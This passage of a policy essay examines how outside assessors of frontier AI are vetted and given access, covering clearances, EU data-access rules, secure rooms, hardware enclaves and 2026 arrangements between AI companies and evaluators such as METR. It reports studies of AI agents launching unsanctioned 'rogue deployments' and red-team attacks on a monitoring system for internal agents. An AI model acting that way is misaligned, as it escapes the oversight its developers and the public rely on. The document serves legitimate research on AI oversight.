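1. An applicant needs a sponsor. She can't apply on her own. A government agency, or a contractor that the government has already cleared as a firm, has to state that her work requires access to classified information.
2. Investigators examine her past. She fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, travel, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, compare it with official records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview her and people who know her.
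3. An adjudicator decides. This official weighs the findings against 13 guidelines in a directive known as SEAD-4, which include allegiance, foreign influence, finances and personal conduct. The guidelines call for a judgement of the whole person, with any doubt resolved in favour of national security.
4. Whoever holds the information decides whether she needs it. A clearance makes her eligible but doesn't entitle her to see any particular document.
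5. The government can withdraw the clearance. Automated checks of official records continue while she holds it. If an agency moves to revoke it, she normally receives written reasons and can reply and appeal. Courts rarely help, because the US Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

New clearances take too long to process for many tests. In late 2024 the agency took roughly eight months on average to process a new Top Secret clearance and four to five months for a Secret one, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. These times fluctuate a lot, and Top Secret cases took more than a year during a large backlog in 2019. Outside evaluators may get only a week with a new model, so a government could supply cleared testers only if it had cleared them in advance.

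A security clearance also leaves much of the vetting undone. Adjudicators don't assess whether a researcher is a good scientist, and they pay far more attention to foreign interests than to whether she owns shares in the company she will examine. Most AI know-how isn't classified, so a company can turn away a cleared researcher as easily as any other. Non-citizens can't hold an ordinary clearance, though a few with rare skills get a limited authorisation that goes no higher than Secret.

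### Access permits for private reactor firms

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made almost all knowledge of nuclear reactors a US government monopoly. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, which they could hardly design without the government's data. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear programme, therefore began issuing access permits to firms.

The AEC vetted firms and their employees separately. To get Confidential data, the lower level, a firm only had to show a potential use in its business, trade or profession, while Secret data required a stronger case. The AEC then cleared the employees who would handle the documents, with a lighter investigation for Confidential material than for Secret. A permit covered stated categories of data, and the holder had to follow the government's security rules.

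The scheme let many firms learn about reactors without making the data public, and it became less necessary as the AEC declassified most civilian reactor technology later in the decade. A scheme for access to AI know-how could copy its separate checks on an organisation's need and a person's trustworthiness. The test of need is a worse model, because it suited firms that wanted to build reactors. A group that wanted to check whether the reactors were safe would have found it harder to describe a business use, so a scheme meant for scrutiny would have to accept scrutiny as a need.

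### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee from 1947 to 1952. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead a few months later. Oppenheimer had made enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became the AEC's chairman in 1953.

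That November a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secrets, and in December the AEC suspended his clearance. Its letter listed 24 allegations, ending with the charge that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Nearly all of them concerned his Communist friends and associations in the 1930s and 1940s, most of which the AEC had known about when it confirmed his clearance in 1947.

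A three-man board heard the case in private over about four weeks in the spring of 1954. The AEC's lawyer could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers couldn't see because they had no clearance. The FBI had also been tapping Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing reports to the AEC. The board found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The AEC's commissioners agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. They said they based their decision on defects in his character and on his associations, not on his advice.

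The case had some substance, since Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers during the war about an approach from a friend on behalf of the Soviets. But the AEC had accepted much the same record in 1947, and since then mainly the politics and his standing with the people in charge had changed. If the aim had been to protect secrets, the AEC could have stopped consulting him and let his clearance lapse. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision against him because the process had been flawed.

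Clearance guidelines have to be flexible because people can be untrustworthy in many ways, but that flexibility also lets an official remove an adviser for his opinions and give a different reason. An AI scheme that relied on clearances would give a government that power over outside assessors. The scheme could limit the danger by requiring written reasons, giving the assessor's lawyer access to the evidence, and having someone outside the agency hear the appeal. Without these safeguards, other assessors may conclude that giving unwelcome advice could get them removed.

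### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Another part of the DSA, Article 40(4), covers data that platforms don't publish. Each EU country has appointed an independent regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where a platform has its EU base decides who qualifies as a vetted researcher. That is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the law then covered. Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, but that coordinator only gives an opinion.

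The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires each applicant to belong to a research organisation, declare independence from relevant commercial interests and promise to publish the results free of charge. The application must name the project's funders, explain why the research needs the data and describe how the team will protect it. Unlike a security clearance, the vetting does not cover applicants' debts or relatives, although the coordinator may take longer to decide if it sees a risk to EU security.

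The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and conditions of access. The platform can ask for changes only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It has to substantiate the danger, and the coordinator considers how likely and severe the harm is and whether the conditions already reduce it. If the platform still disagrees, it can request mediation at its own expense, which can extend the process by up to 65 working days. The coordinator doesn't have to take part and isn't bound by the outcome.

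A trade secret therefore doesn't automatically defeat a request. The regulation treats commercial considerations as a reason to change how the researcher gets the data, for instance by adding a confidentiality agreement or keeping the data in a secure computing environment. This is probably the best idea in Article 40 for an AI scheme to borrow. But with a training technique that a researcher could remember, the regulator would soon have to decide whether to let her see it at all.

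Results so far have been poor. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of three from two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for data from TikTok on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the request, which had failed five of seven criteria.

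Although all the team's members worked full-time at universities, the team had not proved that they were eligible researchers, because some of its documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision. It had also said too little about commercial independence, security, the choice of data and what it would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating the form like a grant proposal, when it was a legal request that someone could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start, which is sensible but favours large, well-staffed universities. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), as amended, gives a rejected applicant 14 days to ask for a review.

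Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, his notes on a September conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, Bruns (2026) reports that regulators had not approved any application under Article 40(4). The same month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. The two accounts conflict, unless AlgorithmWatch had applied but not yet received any data.

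Nearly a year after the portal opened, almost nobody had gained access. Some of the delay is normal for a new procedure that depends on one overloaded office. An established official intermediary can handle far more requests. France's statistical secrecy committee, which controls researchers' access to 579 sources of administrative data, examines nearly 750 requests a year, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. But the committee deals mainly with public bodies' data, and it doesn't face large companies that might sue.

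On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so Article 40 will apply to OpenAI from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and that it is unclear whether the ordinary chat function counts as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Vetted researchers will be able to request data that helps them study dangers such as those to elections, public health or children. Article 40 seems unlikely to let them find out how OpenAI trained its models, or to cover a model that the company uses only internally.

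### An intermediary for AI models

The Mozilla-backed report proposed a similar body for AI in 2024, before Article 40(4) was in use. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that developers shouldn't make the final decision on who gets privileged access. An independent body would select and vet researchers, give them subsidised use of models, and authorise access to unreleased models, internal data and documents. Researchers would work through a special interface, an isolated test environment or a system that only answers queries.

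The body could start voluntarily, within an existing public institution or with industry funding. But Harrington and Vermeulen doubt that goodwill would be enough, because developers had already failed to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access to unreleased models. They think a law modelled on Article 40, with the same narrow grounds for refusal, may be necessary. They would add an expert panel, since a general regulator is badly placed to judge a project's scientific merit. For the United States they suggest the National Science Foundation, which already allocates computing power to researchers, and for Europe the EU's AI Office. They also want some researchers to have continuing access for monitoring, without reapplying for each project.

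The panel would fix a weakness in Article 40, since the Irish decision was based largely on documents and safeguards. It might not fix the delays. By the report's own account, few people have the expertise, and the same specialists are in demand at the companies and the evaluators. The proposal is also less convincing for training recipes than for access to models, because an office that holds applications to examine several developers' secrets, with some description of those secrets, would itself be worth spying on. Its staff would need clearances or something like them, which neither Article 40 nor the proposal provides for.

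Who counts as a researcher would matter as much as who does the vetting. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that the EU's definition of a research organisation, which the DSA uses, may exclude people at organisations that also campaign, and these are often the people who study AI's effects on society. Strictly applying a requirement of independence from commercial interests could also exclude evaluators that sell their services to AI companies.

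### Foreign nationals

American export law already restricts which foreign nationals may see certain technology. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The rule applies to the release itself, so it would cover a visiting assessor as well as an employee.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts the episode and argues against barring foreigners from frontier AI work. It cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers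 in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would affect a smaller share, though still a large number of people, because the estimate includes naturalised citizens and permanent residents, whom export law doesn't count as foreign persons.

The article's alternative is the technology control plan, which defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades. Such a plan sets out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions, and covers physical and information security, screening, training and regular self-checks. An AI company would also have to log staff prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

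Under the plan, vetting would be stricter for people who could do more harm. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on official lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether the models can help with weapons or hacking, would face questions about travel to certain countries, business ties and contacts with foreign officials. The few who could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance investigation. Some Chinese nationals would still need individual licences. Just Security acknowledges that companies may have to keep them out of weapons-related tests altogether, because the rules on military technology presume that licences will be refused.

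The argument for stricter limits is that screening can't detect every risk. A researcher may be honest when she passes and come under pressure later, for example through relatives at home. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A control plan can't stop her from passing on what she remembers, and RAND's experts worried most about spies getting information from people. Companies' own checks may also be weak. Just Security cites Senate testimony that a California law can prevent employers from checking for foreign influence, because they must offer candidates a copy of an outside investigator's report. Insiders have also been accused of theft. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, with stealing trade secrets about its AI computing systems.

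These are serious points, but a ban is a very blunt check. Suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example are foreign nationals, including both thieves. The imperfect check stops 1.6 thieves on average and turns away about 50 honest people. Barring all 500 foreign nationals would stop both thieves but turn away 498 honest people. It also would not stop a citizen who sells secrets for money. A ban makes more sense for a few posts where one leak could be disastrous and many other qualified people are available, and a control plan can include such posts.

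Just Security also favors having the government do some of the vetting. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies help with it, and the agencies could keep their intelligence to themselves and send the company only a recommendation. Government vetting would improve detection, but the person being vetted might never learn what the file contained or get a chance to correct it, which was much of what went wrong in Oppenheimer's case.

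Strict limits would especially hurt outside scrutiny. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests American models before release, and most of its staff are foreign persons under US law. If a rule like the one in the June letter applied to unreleased models, the institute would need a US government license to continue that work. The US government could then block one of the few examiners that doesn't answer to it.

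## Secure rooms, locked devices and enclaves

Vetting makes it less likely that a visitor wants to take anything, and the setting she works in limits how much she can take if the vetting fails. There are four main settings. A secure room is one she can't take documents or devices out of. A terminal laptop displays material that stays on the company's servers. A research enclave is a remote computing environment where she can analyse records but not download them. A hardware enclave is a protected part of a chip that can run her test on the company's model without showing the company the test or showing her the model.

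### How much a visitor could carry out

How well a setting protects a secret depends mainly on the secret's size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has a terabyte of weights. A 200-word training recipe, at six characters a word including spaces, takes up 1,200 bytes, so the weights are about 830 million times larger.

Suppose the visitor can only read the screen and retype what she sees at 40 words a minute, which is four bytes a second. Or suppose she smuggles in a camera and takes a picture every second, each capturing 5,000 bytes. The table shows how long each method would take if she never stopped.

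| Material | Assumed size | Retyping it | Photographing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 7,900 years | 6 years |
| Sample of training transcripts | 1 gigabyte | 8 years | 2 days |
| Training code | 5 megabytes | 2 weeks | 17 minutes |
| A 200-word recipe | 1.2 kilobytes | 5 minutes | 1 second |

The sizes are round guesses, but making any of them ten times larger or smaller wouldn't change the pattern. Weights are safe from anyone who can't connect a storage device or reach a network. A ban on cameras matters most for transcripts and code. No control on copying protects the recipe, because a visitor can read it a few times and write it down after leaving.

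The same goes for the results she sends out. If a scheme lets her send out one megabyte a day, smuggling out the weights would take about 2,700 years, but a single day's allowance would hold 800 copies of the recipe.

### Rooms and terminals

The proposal to use secure rooms for AI audits came after two leaks. In 2023 Meta began sending its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week it was on the internet forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a firm Mistral had shared it with. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish worry that companies will respond by limiting outsiders to querying their models, which the three think is too little for a good audit.

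Volkov and colleagues suggest using a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), the kind of room where governments handle intelligence secrets. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings at the door. The walls block sound and radio signals, armed guards control entry, and staff regularly check for devices left behind. Inside, an auditor can work freely with the weights and gradients. The room also needs enough computing hardware, or a link to it, to run the model. Volkov and colleagues would put such rooms in universities and cities with many AI companies, or use ones that universities already have.

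They believe the benefits of the rooms would outweigh the drawbacks, but they give no figures and call the post an opinion piece. They don't know whether working in one would slow an auditor by 20% or by a factor of ten. The slowdown could be large for interpretability researchers, who rely on their own software, because someone would have to inspect every tool before it entered the room. The Mistral case is also a poor example, as they partly concede in a note. Mistral had shared its model with business partners who were developing products and would have been unlikely to agree to do that work in a guarded room.

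Volkov and colleagues' less restrictive option is a laptop with no USB port, printer connection or video output. Its stripped-down operating system only checks who the user is and opens an encrypted link to the company's research system. The researcher sees the material on the screen and types commands, but the files stay on the company's system. The company can watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely. France's secure data centre for researchers has long issued a similar terminal, which users unlock with a fingerprint.

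However, a locked laptop can't stop anyone from photographing its screen. By the table's figures, the laptop is nearly as good as a secure room for protecting weights but much worse for protecting training code. A company could reasonably let an assessor query an unreleased model from a locked laptop at home but ask her to come in to read the code that trained it.

### What statistical offices have learned

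Statistical offices had to let outsiders study tax, census and business records long before AI companies faced a similar problem. Many organise their rules around the Five Safes, a framework that Felix Ritchie and colleagues developed at Britain's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. It asks five questions:

- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data?
- Safe people: can the office trust the researchers to follow the rules?
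- Safe data: how much could the records reveal about a person or firm?
- Safe settings: does the place of work prevent copying?
- Safe outputs: could the published results expose anyone?

An office can relax one of these if it tightens the others. It can let anyone download a heavily anonymised file, because the data are safe enough without further controls. If researchers need the detailed records, the office has to rely on the other four. The same is true of most AI know-how, because a training log without its sensitive details may no longer answer the research question.

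In the United States, the Census Bureau and its partner agencies have more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly at universities, which serve roughly a thousand researchers. Applicants submit a proposal, pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can bring five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Approved researchers analyse the records through a terminal while the records stay on the bureau's servers. Approval commonly takes six months or more, so AI assessors under such a scheme would need approval well before a model was ready to test, just as testers would with security clearances.

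Staff check a researcher's results before she can take them away. Suppose one table gives the average pay of a firm's 11 workers as $52,000, and another gives the average for the ten who aren't managers as $50,000. Neither describes an individual, but anyone with both can work out that the manager earns 11 × $52,000 − 10 × $50,000, or $72,000. Checkers therefore have to compare new results with old ones, which gets harder as results accumulate. Census Bureau researchers tried this kind of attack on the bureau's published 2010 tables. Using commercial databases as well, they correctly identified about 17% of the population, although some demographers dispute how much of that was better than guesswork.

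Known breaches by researchers in these schemes appear to be rare and mostly careless, such as writing down a figure before a checker has released it. Penalties probably help. Statistics Denmark can suspend a researcher's whole institution after a serious breach, which gives colleagues a reason to watch each other. This record is encouraging for large AI datasets but less so for recipes. An economist gains little by memorising a few pay records, but a rival company might pay a great deal for one paragraph of a recipe, and a check at the door would not detect that a researcher had memorised it.

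Some schemes never show researchers the records. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with the French video platform Dailymotion. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data in the same format, which they used to write a program to test whether the platform's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion read the program, approved it and ran it on the real data, and the researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote such videos.

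The arrangement protected users' data and avoided a lengthy legal review, but Dailymotion could have refused the question. Beers and Toner note that the owner had this right in every OpenMined deployment up to then. They want laws to require companies to accept important research, since the technology has removed much of the companies' excuse for refusing.

### Why the evaluator has secrets too

Rooms, terminals and research enclaves all protect the owner of the material. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an evaluation must also protect the evaluator's privacy. A privacy problem arises when either the model's owner or the evaluator needs information for their work that the other wants to withhold. If this happens in both directions, the problem is mutual.

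E's most obvious secret is her list of test questions. If they get into the model's training data, a good score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues think she may need to hide her methods too, and compare the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognised official tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other readings, and made the emission controls work properly only during those tests. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system being tested.

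The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting its secrets. The easiest way to find out is to watch her work, but this can also reveal her test questions, which the developer doesn't need to see. Most outside tests run on the developer's own servers, where it could record everything. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their data, but an evaluator may have no way to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private puzzles.

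Bucknall and colleagues consider the objection that secrecy makes evaluations worse. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a company can instead share more about its model, and that independence is worth having evaluators rediscover a few things. This is convincing for test questions but less so for methods, because the developer's staff may be the only people who know enough to notice a flaw in a method. They also suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators to reassure the public.

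Researchers have identified three possible ways to keep an evaluation confidential. A neutral intermediary could watch the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know, if a company would give up that much control. Cryptography could prove that nobody had logged the questions, though the researchers knew of no existing work that did this. Hardware enclaves are the third option and have since made the most progress.

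### How a secret test meets a secret model

A hardware enclave encrypts its data in the computer's memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. It can also prove what software it is running, through remote attestation. As *Attestable Audits* (2025) explains, the chip measures its firmware and the software inside the enclave, and any change to the software changes the measurement. The chip then signs the measurements with a secret key that nobody can extract. If the signature and measurements match what the two sides expect, they know that the agreed program is running.

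The first trial across two organisations took place in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how OpenMined, Anthropic and staff from Britain's AI Safety Institute carried it out:

1. Anthropic put a model on its own server and the institute put its test questions on another. Each also provided a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the fakes to write the evaluation program and submitted it, with rules on what could go in and who would get the results.
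3. Both organisations read the program and signed it.
4. They checked the enclave's fingerprints through attestation services run by Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA.
5. Each server sent its real material to the enclave over an encrypted link.
6. The program put the questions to the model, and the results went only to the researcher.
7. The enclave erased what was left and shut down.

GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five questions from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's, so the material wasn't really secret. Approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call. All but 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went on agreeing what to run. Trask and colleagues think engineers can easily shorten the computing, but that the agreement is harder to speed up. The researcher could see the model's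 architecture, and Anthropic could see the evaluation code, so neither side's know-how was fully hidden.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed the main milestone because neither side risked a real secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had risked one. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on its own prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the design also hides Google's inference code, the software that runs the model and would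 reveal much of its architecture.

This is progress, but on an easy case, because Flash-Lite is a small model that was about a year old and the test consisted of a list of prompts. The largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of traffic between the chips could reveal proprietary details. Many tests of dangerous abilities also give a model tools and a long task, which is harder to seal off than a list of prompts.

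There has also been some progress on letting evaluators look inside a model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, that lets an auditor record activations and calculate gradients inside an enclave. Controls on what leaves the enclave are essential, since enough activations can help someone reconstruct the model.

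Pour Demain tried it with GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA chips. The enclave slowed the model by about a third during inspection, compared with 5–7% in ordinary use. Inspecting activations makes the main processor and the graphics chips exchange many more messages, all of which the enclave has to encrypt. In a more detailed breakdown, the inspection tools alone made the model take three and a half times as long, so the enclave caused the smaller part of the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, but the enclave's slowdown is modest enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures.

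Attestation could also help evaluators check that the company sells the same model they tested. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes a verifiable record of which model, software and standing instructions it has approved. If a company ran its public product this way, an evaluator could compare the public model's fingerprint with that of the tested model without learning anything else about either one.

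Enclaves shift the evaluator's trust to the chip makers and whoever checks the fingerprints. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break enclaves by observing their side effects or interfering with their memory, and some of these attacks require physical access to the machine. In the 2026 pilot the machines were in Google's cloud, so the Singapore institute relied partly on Google's equipment to keep its questions from Google. That seems acceptable for most safety benchmarks, but a government might insist on a neutral data centre for classified questions about weapons.

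### RUSI's list of risks and controls

All these settings can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a stolen password. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list the ways for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts and three workshops. The list has seven risks:

- theft of the model
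- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer made it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the project ends

Hurel and colleagues rate these risks as low, medium or high for each kind of access. They rate the right to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, and querying a model and seeing evaluation results as the least. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft but only a medium risk of reconstruction, while access to training data and methods carries a high risk of reconstruction. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

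Stolen credentials and lingering access make every other risk worse and are the cheapest to address. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically and a checklist for when an evaluator leaves. These precautions should come before any expensive secure room, because an enclave does little good if a former evaluator's account still works.

RUSI's first recommendation is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation." The ratings make that advice harder to follow because they give a security officer the risks of granting each kind of access but not the risks of refusing it, such as a dangerous ability going undiscovered. A scheme could also record, next to each risk, what the evaluator would miss without the access. It could require a company that refuses a request to name the controls that would make the access acceptable.

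### What is left to protect an idea

The surest way to protect an idea is not to show it, and sometimes an enclave can make this possible by returning only a count or a score. If the assessor has to read the recipe, the only safeguards left are those that restrict what people do. To guard against evaluators reconstructing what they have read, Hurel and colleagues suggest need-to-know approval, dividing up the material, and contracts that bar evaluators from using what they learn to compete.

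A confidentiality agreement lets the company sue, but only after the secret is out. The case is also hard to prove, because a rival that adopts the method can claim, often truthfully, to have found it independently. A small nonprofit couldn't pay damages close to the company's loss. The fear of never being invited back is probably a stronger deterrent, though it also discourages assessors from annoying the company.

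Limits on later employment address the most likely leak, in which an assessor joins a competitor and uses what she knows without copying a file. If other researchers usually rediscover a technique within a year, a one-year limit is long enough to remove most of its value to the new employer. But California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. The limits would also deter candidates in a field where the same few specialists move between companies and evaluators. An evaluator's organisation could instead give departing staff a long paid notice period, during which they remain employees but see no new sensitive information.

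Dividing the material among assessors means that no single one can leak all of it. Suppose four assessors each have a 1% chance of leaking whatever they see. If all four read everything, the chance of a full leak is about 4%. If each reads a different quarter, a rival gets everything only if all four leak, and the chance of that is one in 100 million if the leaks are independent. The true figure would be higher, since a spy who recruits one assessor will probably approach the others. There is still about a 4% chance that at least one quarter leaks, and that may be the only part a rival lacked.

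The larger drawback of dividing the material among specialists is that nobody sees how the pieces fit together, which can lead to the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues describe. A compromise is to let one lead assessor read everything while specialists see only their own parts. The chance of losing the whole recipe is then about 1%, and only the lead assessor needs the strictest vetting and the longest wait before joining a competitor.

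## The terms Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors in 2026

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to settle with outside assessors what the assessors could open, whom they could talk to and what they could publish. The terms improved over the year, more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but in every case the company gave access voluntarily.

### One exercise with four developers

From 16 February to 16 March, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report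 on all four. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but couldn't veto it, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. But METR also let any company leave the exercise without public notice at any point before approving its own information for release, so a reader can't tell whether only four companies took part. If companies with bad results were the most likely to leave, the published results would look better than the full set. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms would have kept such departures secret.

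The companies could also have METR remove or anonymise any non-public information about them. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions, so it left out some interesting supporting details without saying so. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It didn't contest many redactions, it avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These admissions are a reason to trust METR's account, but they also suggest that assessors who depend on companies' invitations will soften their reports without being asked.

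METR could still criticise a single company in public. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR answered in May that the evidence in the report didn't support this. A staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence. It published its review of the original report alongside a second review that took Anthropic's planned corrections into account, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

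### Summer visits to OpenAI

OpenAI's terms were tighter at that stage. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought and use a "railfree" version when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. But METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it posted.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and issued them devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published.

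OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Some delay makes sense because describing an unpatched weakness helps attackers. It is harder to defend terms that let OpenAI redact the summary and barred the researchers from independently disclosing the redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

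METR separately investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI that summer. On 28 July, according to its *Updates*, METR published an outline of the questions an outside investigation of such an episode should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share the results. METR's staff spent six days on site over three visits, and it published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in. Negotiating access after an incident takes time, during which memories fade and logs expire. A company could avoid that delay by agreeing the terms in advance.

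### The September pledges and the Accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, reports that Altman pledged "employee-like access" to internal systems.

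Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the accord's clause on outsiders as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description specifies how much the assessor sees or who controls publication, so a company could probably comply with a short contract covering one system. Altman's pledge was much more demanding, and the later dispute over OpenAI's programme is largely about whether to hold the company to that pledge or to the accord.

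Ten days after Amodei's essay, METR published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that it had done under the old terms. METR had ten business days of access through an interface, under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version that appeared in Anthropic's document about the model.

In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

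On 14 October METR published its own proposals, calling on developers to let assessors interview staff in private, and to allow timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions. All three address weaknesses in METR's earlier arrangements. The public had waited ten weeks for the monitoring summary, and companies had removed details from the Frontier Risk Report without readers knowing. Private interviews matter because an employee who thinks a safeguard is failing may not say so in front of a manager.

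### Anthropic's agreement with METR

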